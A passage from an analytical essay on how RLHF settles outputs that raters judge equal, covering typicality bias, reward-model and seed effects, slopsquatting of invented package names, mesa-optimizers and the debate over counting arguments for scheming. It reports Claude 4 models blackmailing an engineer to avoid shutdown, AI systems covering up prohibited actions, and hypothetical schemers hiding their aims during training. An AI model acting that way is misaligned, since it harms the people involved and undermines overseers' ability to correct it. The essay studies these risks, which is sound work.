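Putting this score into the formula for the best policy multiplies π₀(y) by a further power of itself:

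π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Two outputs of equal quality then no longer keep their reference odds. Training raises those odds to the power γ. Starting from odds of 3 to 1, again as an illustration:

| γ | When this happens | Odds after training | Share of the more typical output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No typicality bias | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 2 | α equals β | 9 to 1 | 90% |
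| 4 | α is three times β | 81 to 1 | 98.8% |

Weakening the KL penalty makes β smaller and γ larger, so the same slight taste in raters has a stronger effect on the model.

Raising probabilities to a power can also turn a minority behavior into the majority one. Suppose the reference model checks for other copies of the folder 60% of the time, but in sixty different ways, each with a probability of 1%. It deletes the folder at once 20% of the time, always with the same command, so checking is three times as common as deleting at once. At γ = 2, the delete command has a weight of 0.2², or 0.04, while the sixty ways of checking together have a weight of 60 × 0.01², or 0.006. The trained model would delete at once nearly seven times as often as it checked, even though no rater rated checking lower.

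The measured α may not apply directly to these formulas, because Zhang and colleagues fitted it to the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), while the formula for γ uses the log-probability of the whole response. If raters respond to the per-token average, γ for two responses of n tokens each is 1 + α/(βn). With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, γ is 6.7 for one-token answers but about 1.06 for hundred-token answers. The sharpening would then be strong for short answers and slight for long ones, and the reversal in the folder example would require short commands.

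The pairs were also tied on correctness, not on overall rating. Raters gave one response a higher helpfulness score, and some of that difference may have been deserved, since a conventional answer can be clearer than an equally correct but odd one. The data therefore show how raters lean when two responses are equally correct, but not what happens after a rater has called two responses equally good.

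The behaviour of finished models at least fits the account. In one of the paper's examples, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee gave the same joke each time. Asked to name a US state, models kept answering with a few such as California and Texas. They could still give other answers. When Zhang and colleagues asked for several answers along with their probabilities, the diversity of creative writing rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, and the method recovered about two thirds of the diversity the model had before its later training. Repeating a joke is harmless, but the mechanism works the same way when the less typical option is the safer one.

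### Leanings left over in the reward model

When two tied outputs get slightly different scores, dividing by β magnifies the gap. If β is 0.1 and A scores 0.1 more than B, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that a rater would choose A only 52.5% of the time, but the best policy multiplies the odds of A over B by 2.7. A gap of 0.5 predicts that a rater would choose A 62% of the time and multiplies the odds by 148. Training is supposed to work this way when the gap reflects a real difference, but the policy will also amplify a gap that is only an accident of how the reward model was built.

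A reward model usually starts as a copy of a pretrained language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined how ten leading reward models, each built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, scored one-word answers to 54 variations on questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models ranked words about achievement and independence higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words about love and friendship lower. The study builds on earlier work on two reward models, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, that a single developer had trained on the same preference data. The Gemma version gave its top scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama version to variants of "Freedom".

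Christian and colleagues found the same split in the word probabilities of the underlying models before any preference training. They then trained their own reward models from both starting points, using the same data and settings for each, and varied the source and amount of data between comparisons. They describe the difference as surprisingly durable. They also compared the chat versions of Llama and Gemma in 21 pairings of different sizes. Relative to Gemma, Llama leaned more towards "Freedom" than "Love" in every pairing, and the difference mostly grew with size.

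Neither answer is wrong, and a rater could reasonably call them equal. A developer probably chose Llama or Gemma for its performance, licence or price, but that choice also determined which word got the higher score.

People choose which base model to use, but in *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) removed that choice. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five at each size differed only in the random seed, a number that determined a model's starting values and which sample of the pretraining text it saw. From each model, they trained five reward models per task, again with different seeds, for a total of 25 per task and size.

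The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on comparisons held back from training. At the largest size, accuracy averaged 71.4% on summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and 69.2% on helpfulness in dialogue, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. A developer with only these figures would have little reason to pick one model over another. The researchers then had the reward models choose the best of 16 outputs for the same prompt. Two reward models with different pretraining seeds chose different outputs more than half the time, on both tasks and at all three sizes.

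That figure alone could be harmless, because several of the 16 outputs may have been about equally good, and two reward models that give similar scores can easily pick different outputs as the best. Other results are harder to dismiss. Reward models with a different pretraining seed scored the chosen outputs significantly lower than the model that chose them, so each model was partly picking outputs that it overrated. Disagreement also increased when the researchers used a reward model for reinforcement learning, particularly with a weak KL penalty, because the language model moved towards outputs unlike those in the comparisons.

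Averaging several reward models with different seeds helped, because their individual errors partly cancelled out. A developer can therefore use averaging to reduce accidental tie-breaks, but it won't remove errors that all the models share. For example, when models were trained to write factually accurate summaries, the summaries became too short whichever reward models the researchers combined.

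Some of the randomness comes from the ratings. *When Labelers Stay Silent*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, reports that letting raters declare a tie removes harmful noise and improves training, though it doesn't determine which of the tied options training favors.

### Models that pass the same tests

Reward models are one case of a wider problem. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data of the kind they were trained on. The training signal then can't determine which of these models the developer gets, so an arbitrary detail such as the random seed may determine it, even if the models differ in ways that matter later.

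The researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting values. On ordinary photographs the average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs the average fell to 19.7%, and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Copies that did slightly better on ordinary photographs didn't reliably do better on pixelated ones, so the usual test would not have helped a developer choose among them.

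In another experiment, the researchers built 100 models that judge how similar two sentences are, by pretraining the language model BERT five times and fine-tuning each version twenty separate times. The models' scores correlated with human judgments at between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then tested whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The models' gender associations correlated with the real share of women in each profession at 0.7 in some models but only 0.3 in others. A company that used one of these models to sort job applications would have got a stronger or weaker gender association depending on the random seeds used in training, and could have learned little about this from the accuracy figures.

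D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with defects built into the data. If doctors have drawn ink marks around the skin lesions they think are cancerous, every classifier trained on those pictures will learn to rely on the ink. That case resembles an inversion. When identically trained models fail in different ways, the training signal didn't favor one of their behaviors over another, as in a tie.

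Developers can partly test whether the ratings determined a behavior by training again with a different seed and seeing whether it changes. A change suggests that the ratings didn't determine it. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence that they did, because runs that start from the same model can break a tie the same way each time. In the KL formula, every run with the same reference model and the same scores has the same optimum. Someone who repeated only the last stage of training could therefore find perfect agreement on a behavior that the ratings didn't determine.

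The experiments from 2020 and 2023 used models that are now very old, but seeds still affect how newer ones behave. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports on language models that researchers fine-tuned five times with the same data and settings. In the most extreme case, a one-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.73 on a measure of harmful answers with one seed and 0.82 with another. Fine-tuning increased harmfulness under every seed, so the seed affected only the size of the increase. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave 150 small models the same safety training. The pattern of which harmful requests the models refused was nearly identical within one pretraining run (a correlation of 0.984) but less similar after a new pretraining seed (0.811).

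These experiments show that models trained on identical data can still differ in important behaviour because of the random seed. None of the experiments began with raters calling two outputs equal, so extending the result to rating ties is an inference. It is a modest one, since a tie gives training even less direction than an ordinary comparison. The models were also small. Leading developers rarely pretrain a large model twice just to compare the results, so there is little public evidence on how much the seed matters at that scale.

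### Whether the tie-break is informed

A defender of current methods could accept all of this and still object to the word "arbitrary". The reference model learned from a great deal of human writing, much of it by competent people. System administrators, for example, have warned each other for decades about deleting the only copy of a file. A model trained on those warnings may well check for copies first, even if no rater has ever rewarded it for checking. Developers also train models on descriptions of good character, which should influence what the models do when the ratings give no direction. Such a tie-break is closer to an experienced colleague's judgment than to a coin toss. If it usually favours the better option, then making the favoured option even more likely improves the results.

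The best evidence for this view comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study of why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario where they were about to be shut down. The researchers concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training, rather than training that had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, directly or through bad generalisation from other tasks. Nearly all of the relevant safety training consisted of ordinary conversations without tools, so it didn't teach the models how to act as agents, and they fell back on what they had learned in pretraining.

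Three findings support this diagnosis. Misbehaviour was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as one would expect if safety training had changed only the Claude character. Changing only the pretraining-style material improved behaviour. Reinforcement learning also improved behaviour, which would be unlikely if the rewards had caused the problem.

A gap in training isn't quite the same as a tie in ratings, but in both cases the model falls back on what it learned earlier. Here, it fell back on patterns from human text and resorted to blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues suspect the behavior came from science fiction, in which AI systems often behave badly. Pretraining teaches a model what people tend to write, and the most common continuation of a story about an AI facing shutdown may not be what anybody would want to happen.

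More encouragingly, the study found that developers can improve what the model falls back on. The researchers trained models on generated documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, and on stories about AI systems that behave well. A large dataset of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't written with blackmail in mind. In another experiment, training on about 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test reduced misbehaviour to about 1%. Training on 3 million tokens of Claude advising users on their own ethical dilemmas worked as well, and the resulting model did better on a broader assessment. The effects of the constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

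In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) come close to demonstrating that developers can deliberately choose how training breaks a tie. They trained models on documents discussing a specification of the model's intended behaviour, then on examples of good conduct. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which specification the earlier documents discussed.

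These results weaken the last step of the argument. A developer can influence which option a model picks in a tie without foreseeing that tie, because a general disposition can cover cases that nobody listed. Someone who deliberately trains a model to be careful with other people's data has, in a sense, chosen that it should check for copies before deleting a folder.

An agent's good intentions help directly when it can detect the difference that the rater missed. In the folder example, the rater sees only a report, but the agent can search the other disks, so a careful agent may discover that it is about to delete the only copy. When neither can detect the difference, good intentions help only through general habits, such as preferring reversible steps, and those habits don't cover everything. For example, a well-meaning agent that makes up a password instead of generating it randomly will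 still produce a weak one.

Kutasov and colleagues tested scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, all of which a reader of the transcript would recognise as wrong. Their evidence therefore concerns situations that training had not covered but where the right answer was plain, rather than differences that raters can't see. They acknowledge that their tests cover a finite set of scenarios, that most of their experiments used small and mid-sized models, and that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encouraged cheating. In one experiment, filtering the training examples with the preference model Anthropic used for RLHF at the time worked worse than filtering them by whether the model had avoided misbehaving. They believe the preference model was poorly calibrated for such situations.

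Lindsey (2026), writing for another Anthropic team seven months later, is more cautious about how far character training generalises. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, he judges that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also points to recent cases in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up prohibited actions. These cases are consistent with the earlier experiments, which found that some kinds of training generalise much better than others, but they make it risky to assume that a good character will settle ties in situations far from anything in training.

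Training on human text also doesn't always produce the same preferences. Llama and Gemma both learned from very large collections of human text but tend to use different words, and changing the random seed while keeping the same data changes which requests a model refuses. A model's choice between equally rated outputs can therefore draw on a good deal of human knowledge and still depend on which base model the developer happened to use.

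Researchers could measure how often training favours the better of two options that raters called equal. They would need to know which option in each pair turned out worse and count how often the trained model produced it. The studies of character training measure conduct that graders can already recognise as bad, and the studies of seeds measure how much models vary, so neither provides that count.

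## How an arbitrary choice comes to have large effects

A tie-break in one conversation affects one user, but millions of people use the same trained model, and it can break similar ties the same way each time. The effects can add up even when each choice matters very little.

### Small choices repeated many times

Suppose a company has an agent write a million invoices, and each total ends in exactly half a cent. The company gains half a cent when the agent rounds up and loses half a cent when it rounds down. A rater looking at one invoice has no reason to prefer either. If the agent rounds at random, the gains and losses mostly cancel out, typically leaving a net gain or loss of about $5, which is half a cent times the square root of a million. If the agent always rounds up, the company gains $5,000.

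The agent doesn't have to be perfectly consistent. If ρ is the correlation between any two of n choices, the typical size of the total is

½ × √(n × [1 + (n − 1)ρ])

With a million choices and a correlation of only 0.01, the typical total is about 50,000 cents, a hundred times the total for independent choices. People have habits too, but their habits differ. A thousand clerks might write a thousand invoices each, with every clerk always rounding the same way, but about half of them happening to round up and half down. Their total would typically be about 15,800 cents. Replacing them all with one model that always rounds the same way would make the total about 32 times as large.

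A consistent habit adds up only when its hidden effects don't cancel out across cases. If half of the million documents are refunds, rounding those up costs the company money, and always rounding up gains it nothing overall. If only 49% are refunds, the same habit gains the company 10,000 cents. The habit of deleting a folder without first looking for other copies probably meets this condition, because skipping the check hardly ever makes a deletion safer. A preference for short variable names probably doesn't, because short names make some programs easier to read and others harder.

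Consistency doesn't make harm more likely than benefit. If an accident of training decides which way the agent rounds, and both ways are equally likely, the average total is zero, just as it is with random rounding, but the possible totals are more spread out. The wider spread matters when a large loss does more damage than an equally large gain does good. For example, a company can usually cope with losing a few files in each of its offices, but it may not survive losing its accounts in all of them.

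### Habits that attackers can exploit

People can also exploit a predictable choice to cause harm. As the password study showed, an attacker can first try the strings a model produces most often. Software package names are another case, which researchers have measured over several generations of models.

Programmers install packages of ready-made code from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). Language models sometimes suggest a package that doesn't exist. Normally the installation fails, but anyone with an email address can register an unused name, and neither registry reviews a newcomer's first upload. An attacker can therefore ask a model many programming questions, note the package names it invents, and publish malicious code under one of them, which security researchers call slopsquatting. The next person who follows the same suggestion will install the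 attacker's code.

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) examined 576,000 code samples generated by 16 models. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open-source models didn't exist. The models invented 205,474 different package names.

Invented names are of little use to an attacker unless the model repeats them. To test whether it does, the researchers took 500 prompts that had already produced an invented name and ran each ten more times. According to Socket, a software security company, 43% of the names came back in all ten runs. The researchers' own summary, *Package Hallucinations* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025), gives a figure of about 45% and reports that about 60% came back at least once. Because the test used only such prompts, it measures how consistently invented names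 recur, not how often an ordinary user will encounter one.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Depending on the model, 3.6 to 5.0% of the packages mentioned didn't exist. The lowest rate was about the same as the 3.59% for GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in the earlier study. Smaller models still do much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named, and letting them retrieve outside information reduced this to 11.5%.

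All five models that Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names. An attacker who registered one of these names could reach the customers of several AI companies at once, though registry rules block some of them. Churilov suggests that the models learned the names from the same tutorials, which often refer to packages informally, or that they applied a naming convention too broadly. Either way, one company can't remove the shared error by retraining its own model.

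Some evidence indicates that people and agents act on these suggestions. The researcher Bar Lanyado published a harmless package under a name that models kept inventing, and it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months (Willison, *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*). Eriksen (2026), in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, traced another invented name, react-codeshift, to a batch of AI-written instruction files for coding agents. Other people had copied the files, and the name appeared in 237 code repositories by the time Eriksen registered it to keep attackers from using it. After an initial burst of automated downloads, the package was still downloaded one to four times a day, which Eriksen attributes to agents following the instructions.

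It is less clear how much harm attackers have done this way. Koi Security's *PhantomRaven npm malware hidden in invisible dependencies* (2025) describes 126 malicious packages with more than 86,000 installs. The company believes the attacker chose names that AI models tend to invent, but it didn't measure whether models suggest them. Some of the names could also have come from people. For example, one malicious package was called "unused-imports", and a person could easily shorten the name of the real package "eslint-plugin-unused-imports" to that.

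Churilov found that somebody had registered 25 of 2,282 invented names within about six months, and that at least one of the 25 had carried malware. The list of 104 shared names was accidentally public during that time. This had no detectable effect on registrations, but the comparison was too small to detect an increase of less than roughly tenfold. The models also suggested at least 23 other names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

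An invented package is only partly an example of a rating tie. A rater who only reads the code can't tell a real name from a plausible invention, but a careful rater would take a few seconds to look it up and would prefer the real one. Once an attacker has registered the invented name, the lookup finds a package and no longer reveals the difference. For the same reason, Spracklen and colleagues warn that checking a model's suggestions against a list of existing packages can't fully prevent these attacks.

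The choice between two invented package names is closer to a pure tie, because neither installs anything until someone registers it. But if the model keeps choosing the same name, an attacker has a reason to register it, so the danger comes from repetition, as it does with passwords.

### When overlooked effects compete with rewarded ones

In the examples so far, training does not favour the harmful option, but it does when something raters overlook competes for resources with something they reward.

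*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the state of the world by L attributes, and people's utility U increases with each one. A constraint function C also increases with each attribute and must not exceed zero, so once resources are fully used, more of one attribute means less of another. The designers give an AI system an objective that counts only some of the attributes, and the system changes the world step by step until the objective is as high as possible.

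If this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that counts, and get a higher score, so the process would not have settled.

Their example is a system that recommends online content. People value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure, so the designers count only those. The table shows one possible path, with a starting point chosen for illustration and a minimum of zero for each attribute.

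| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Score | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| Early | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Later | 6.5 | 2.8 | 13.0 | 18.6 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The score rises throughout, but utility rises only at first and ends well below where it started.

Here the loss is limited because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also work out when the loss can be arbitrarily large. First, for every level of utility u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u must be compact. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. This condition holds, for example, if each attribute adds less and less utility for the resources it takes up, under some further conditions on how U and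 C are built. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. If both conditions hold, the loss can be arbitrarily large whichever attributes the objective counts, as long as it leaves something out and the system optimizes it fully.

Suppose raters see only revenue and engagement. If two ways of ranking content do equally well on both, the raters will call them a tie, even if one is much worse for well-being, and the ratings won't favour either. But if the one that is much worse for well-being earns slightly more revenue, the raters will prefer it, and their ratings will create pressure towards the more harmful option.

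In practice, this depends on whether the overlooked attribute competes with a rewarded one. In the model, every attribute uses up shared resources, but some real attributes use very little. An agent that looks for other copies before deleting a folder takes a few extra seconds, so training discourages the check only if speed affects the score. The theorem also describes optimisation that continues to the end. A developer who stopped at the second row of the table, perhaps because of a KL penalty, would have improved the outcome.

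Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. If the system can keep the omitted attributes exactly as they are, every gain in a suitably chosen score is a real gain, but it is hard to protect many attributes that nobody has listed. Alternatively, people can revise the objective at regular intervals. This guarantees some improvement if the system doesn't waste resources, it changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and the objective always includes the attributes that currently matter most. The human in this model sees the state of the world before each revision, including the omitted attributes, whereas raters facing a hidden difference don't have that information.

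### Leanings that matter only in rare decisions

Some leanings affect only a few of a model's decisions, but have a large effect on those. Suppose one kind of decision comes up once in ten million conversations. A random sample of 1.4 million conversations, about the number of comparisons Meta collected for *Llama 2*, would have only a 13% chance of including one. A model that held a billion conversations would make that kind of decision about a hundred times.

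One such decision might be how to divide emergency aid between countries. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to infer how language models would trade off lives in different places. They described two states of the world, asked a model which it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated the question several times, with the options in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each.

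From many such comparisons they estimated the value of each option. Their model treats the value of an option as a random quantity with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x preferred to y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)])

where Φ converts the standardised gap into a probability using the normal distribution. To compare lives, they varied the number N of people in each country X and fitted a curve, U(N) = a ln N + b, with separate values of a and b for each country. The exchange rate between two countries is the ratio of the numbers at which their curves reach the same height. If both curves have the same a, then

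N(US) / N(Japan) = exp([b(Japan) − b(US)] / a)

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States. It also valued American lives less than Chinese ones, and Chinese lives less than Pakistani ones. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny any such preference when asked directly. A rater would probably approve of the denial, and a model with the opposite preferences could give the same answer. The two models would then get the same rating, although they might divide aid very differently.

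The main criticism of the ten-to-one figure is that preferences of this kind shift with the wording of the question. Mazeika and colleagues accept that the judgments of people and language models can vary with framing, which is why they swap the order of the options. If a model always answers "A", swapping turns its answers into an even split, which they count as indifference. But swapping can't show whether the model would have answered "equally good" if that had been an option. A model that would usually have chosen that answer might still lean slightly towards one country when forced to pick, just as human raters do when a dataset has no label for ties.

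The formula can also turn a weak preference into a large exchange rate, because a is in the denominator. Suppose the two values of b differ by 0.23. If a is 1, so that the model responds strongly to the number of people, the exchange rate is about 1.3 to 1. If a is 0.1, the rate is 10 to 1. A rate of 10 to 1 can therefore come from a strong preference between countries, or from a weak one in a model that responds little to the number of people. The two cases would have different consequences. The second model might also make poor decisions about aid, but mainly because it would give too little weight to how many people each option saves.

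It is also uncertain how well a model's forced choices predict its behavior. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models gave the answer with their highest estimated value a little over 60% of the time. This is evidence of a connection, but it doesn't justify using the exchange rates to forecast how an agent would distribute medicine.

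The researchers also found that the values of different models become more similar as the models get larger, and they suspect that overlapping pretraining data cause this. If so, the leanings come from the data rather than from a random seed, though it may still be that no developer chose them. Using models from several companies would then offer less protection than one might hope, as with the 104 package names.

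### Models with different aims and the same ratings

Raters can be indifferent between whole models as well as between single outputs. If two models have different aims but give the same answers throughout training, they will get the same ratings, and their behavior will differ only in situations that training didn't cover. This is the strongest form of the argument, because an aim could affect many decisions in the same direction, including rare ones with very high stakes.

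*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) analyses mesa-optimizers, which are trained models that themselves search for actions that do well by some objective. Training selects a mesa-optimizer for its behaviour, without directly checking which objective produces that behaviour.

In one example, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. Training rewards light. A system that maximises light and one that maximises button presses will both press the button as often as they can. The reward comes when the lamp turns on, not when the button is pressed, and this timing is enough to identify light as the right objective. But training scores the two systems only on their behaviour, which is identical. If someone later installed a light switch that worked better than the button, only the system that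 maximises light would use it.

Hubinger and colleagues infer that when many objectives lead to equally good performance in a training environment, most mesa-optimizers that do well in it will have an unintended one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reason similarly in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was…*, they imagine an AI that has learned to paint a barn red. It might favour red barns, but it might equally favour smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks from its owner. They expect a mixture of such drives. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, they predict that a sufficiently capable AI would pursue something that seems pointless to us and cause human extinction as a side effect.

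In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, they also argue from existing systems. A thoroughly helpful model and one with stranger drives would behave alike in typical cases, they say, so one has to look at unusual cases, such as Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail. The blackmail shows that good behaviour in ordinary conversations doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. It is weaker evidence of a persistent alien aim, since Kutasov and colleagues greatly reduced such behaviour with further training. A critical essay, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, objects more broadly that the book relies on analogies and doesn't offer a theory that data could refute.

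### The dispute over counting

The step from "many aims fit the ratings" to "training will probably find an unintended one" is a counting argument. *Counting arguments in AI safety* sets out the general form: if there are far more Xs than Ys to draw from, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reject this inference. They mainly criticize an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith about scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue its own goals later. Carlsmith's argument is that a schemer could have almost any ultimate goal and still do well in training, while a model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal, so there are in some sense more possible schemers.

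Belrose and Pope respond with a parallel argument that has a false conclusion. Their example is a neural network that learns to add two four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers, and a function that gets all 992 examples right could give any answers to the rest. Almost none of those functions get even half of the remaining sums right. Counting functions would therefore lead us to expect a trained network to fail on new sums, but networks trained this way do learn to add.

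Training can also reach the bad solutions. Other researchers rewarded networks for failing on a separate set of examples, which produced networks that were almost perfect on their training data and no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training on the same task found a network that was 98.5% accurate on new data, even though many bad ones lay close by.

According to Belrose and Pope, both counting arguments depend on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possible outcome when there is no reason to favour any. The results depend on how we divide up the outcomes. A die has a one-in-six chance of showing a six if we count its faces, but one-in-two if we count only "six" and "not six". Carlsmith told them that he relies more on a looser version, in which he claims only that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves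 substantial weight. Belrose and Pope answer that people could have made the same argument about networks that fail on new data.

They also doubt that an AI has an aim separate from its behaviour. In their view, a trained model is a collection of habits that different contexts trigger, and "aim" is a label people apply to the pattern.

Their criticism of plain counting is correct. Each aim has a weight, meaning how readily training produces a model with that aim. The probability of the intended aim is its weight divided by the total weight of all the aims that fit the ratings. Suppose there are a thousand unintended aims, each with a weight of 1. If the intended aim has a weight of 9,000, training will find it 90% of the time. If it has a weight of 100, training will find it only about 9% of the time. The number of alternatives is the same in both cases, so it doesn't determine how likely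 training is to find the intended aim.

But this doesn't show that the intended aim has a large weight. People who still find the argument persuasive reply that it never depended on equal weights, and that unintended aims seem to outweigh the intended one under any plausible weighting. They need evidence for that claim about how training works, and they also have to explain why training so often produces what developers want. For example, chatbots follow instructions in languages that their instruction training didn't include.

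The comparison with networks that fail on new data also has a limit. Researchers know that networks can add because they tested them on sums with known answers. Failures on new data were common before good methods existed, and researchers used these tests to find out which methods worked. When a difference is hidden from raters, nobody has the right answers to test against. And models that do equally well on familiar cases can still differ on unfamiliar ones, as D'Amour and colleagues found with their image classifiers.

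That result also shows that the argument from ties doesn't require models to have inner goals. Two models that have only habits can still share all the habits that training tested and differ in others. The argument claims only that the ratings leave more than one possibility open, so it doesn't require counting the possibilities or estimating how likely the bad ones are.

An experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) gives some support to each side. The researchers trained a program to collect a coin in a video game, always placing the coin at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ignored it and ran to the right. Collecting the coin and running to the right had earned the same reward in training, and the program had learned the unintended aim. But placing the coin at random in a few percent of the training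 levels largely fixed the problem, even though countless strange rules would still have fitted all of those levels. The researchers could do this because they knew they had to vary the coin's position.

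## Whether large hidden differences are rare

One reply to the argument is that ties can hide large differences but hardly ever do, because raters know enough to notice them. A programmer comparing two commands will notice if one permanently deletes files, and a nurse comparing two answers about a fever will notice a dangerous dose. If such people still call two options equal, that is evidence that the options differ little. Most ties presumably concern wording, like the *AlpacaFarm* pairs that differed only in punctuation, and it hardly matters which option training favors in those cases.

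The reply is even stronger if raters' estimates are right on average. In that case, when raters call options A and B equal, the real value of A minus that of B averages zero over all such ties. A model that arbitrarily settled on always producing A would then do as well on average as one that always produced B.

But a difference with an expected value of zero can still be large. Suppose one of two boxes contains a million dollars and nobody knows which. The expected difference between the boxes is zero, yet choosing the wrong one means missing out on a million dollars.

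### Frequency and size

Compared with always picking the better option, the cost of a tie-break is

average loss per tie = share of ties that hide a difference × chance of picking the worse option × size of the difference

The numbers below are invented.

| Share of ties | Chance of the worse pick | Size of the difference | Average loss per tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 10 | 5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 1,000,000 | 50 |
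| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 1,000,000 | 5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 1,000,000 | 90 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 50% | 1,000,000 | 0.5 |

In the second row, 9,999 ties out of 10,000 are harmless, but the average loss is still ten times as high as in the first row, where every tie hides a small difference. Large hidden differences can therefore be rare and still matter a lot in total. Their total effect depends on how quickly differences become rarer as they get larger. Differences ten times as large add a tenth as much to the total if they are a hundred times as rare, but twice as much if they are only five times as rare.

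The third row shows what a well-informed tie-break, such as a model's general habit of caution, could achieve without making hidden differences any rarer.

The 50 in the second row is also the most a developer should pay per tie to find out which option is better. If either option is equally likely to be better, reversing every tie-break without finding out would save nothing.

### Online product tests

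Several other fields have measured how well early signs predict later outcomes, and companies that run large websites do so routinely. In an A/B test, they show a change to a random group of users and compare them with users who didn't get it. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that a typical test lasts between three days and three months, while the companies mostly care about results over a quarter or a year.

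A popular way to bridge the gap is the *surrogate index*, which the economist Susan Athey and colleagues proposed. An analyst first uses past data to learn how a long-term outcome Y, such as revenue after a year, depends on short-term measures S and on what the company already knew about each user, X. The index is the resulting prediction:

μ(S, X) = average Y among users with those values of S and X

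The analyst then computes the index for everyone in the new test and compares the two groups' averages. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions under which this gives the right answer. Which version a user gets must be random, at least among users who are alike in X. The link between the short-term measures and the outcome must be the same in the old data as in the new test. And once S and X are known, the version a user got must make no further difference to the outcome.

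That last assumption rules out hidden differences. If it fails, two versions can look identical on every short-term measure and still have different long-term effects. The index can also mislead when something unmeasured, such as how much free time a user has, affects both the early measures and the outcome. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how a change could then raise short-term engagement but lower long-term retention, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

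In practice the method often works well. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, checked a simple form of it on 200 Netflix tests of personalization algorithms, with 1,098 test groups. They used each group's first 14 days of data to predict its result over 63 days. The predictions led to the same statistical conclusion as the full data about 95% of the time. If Netflix had launched every change with a significantly positive prediction, the full data would have supported 79% of the launches. It would have missed 35% of the changes worth launching, but would have launched none that proved significantly harmful.

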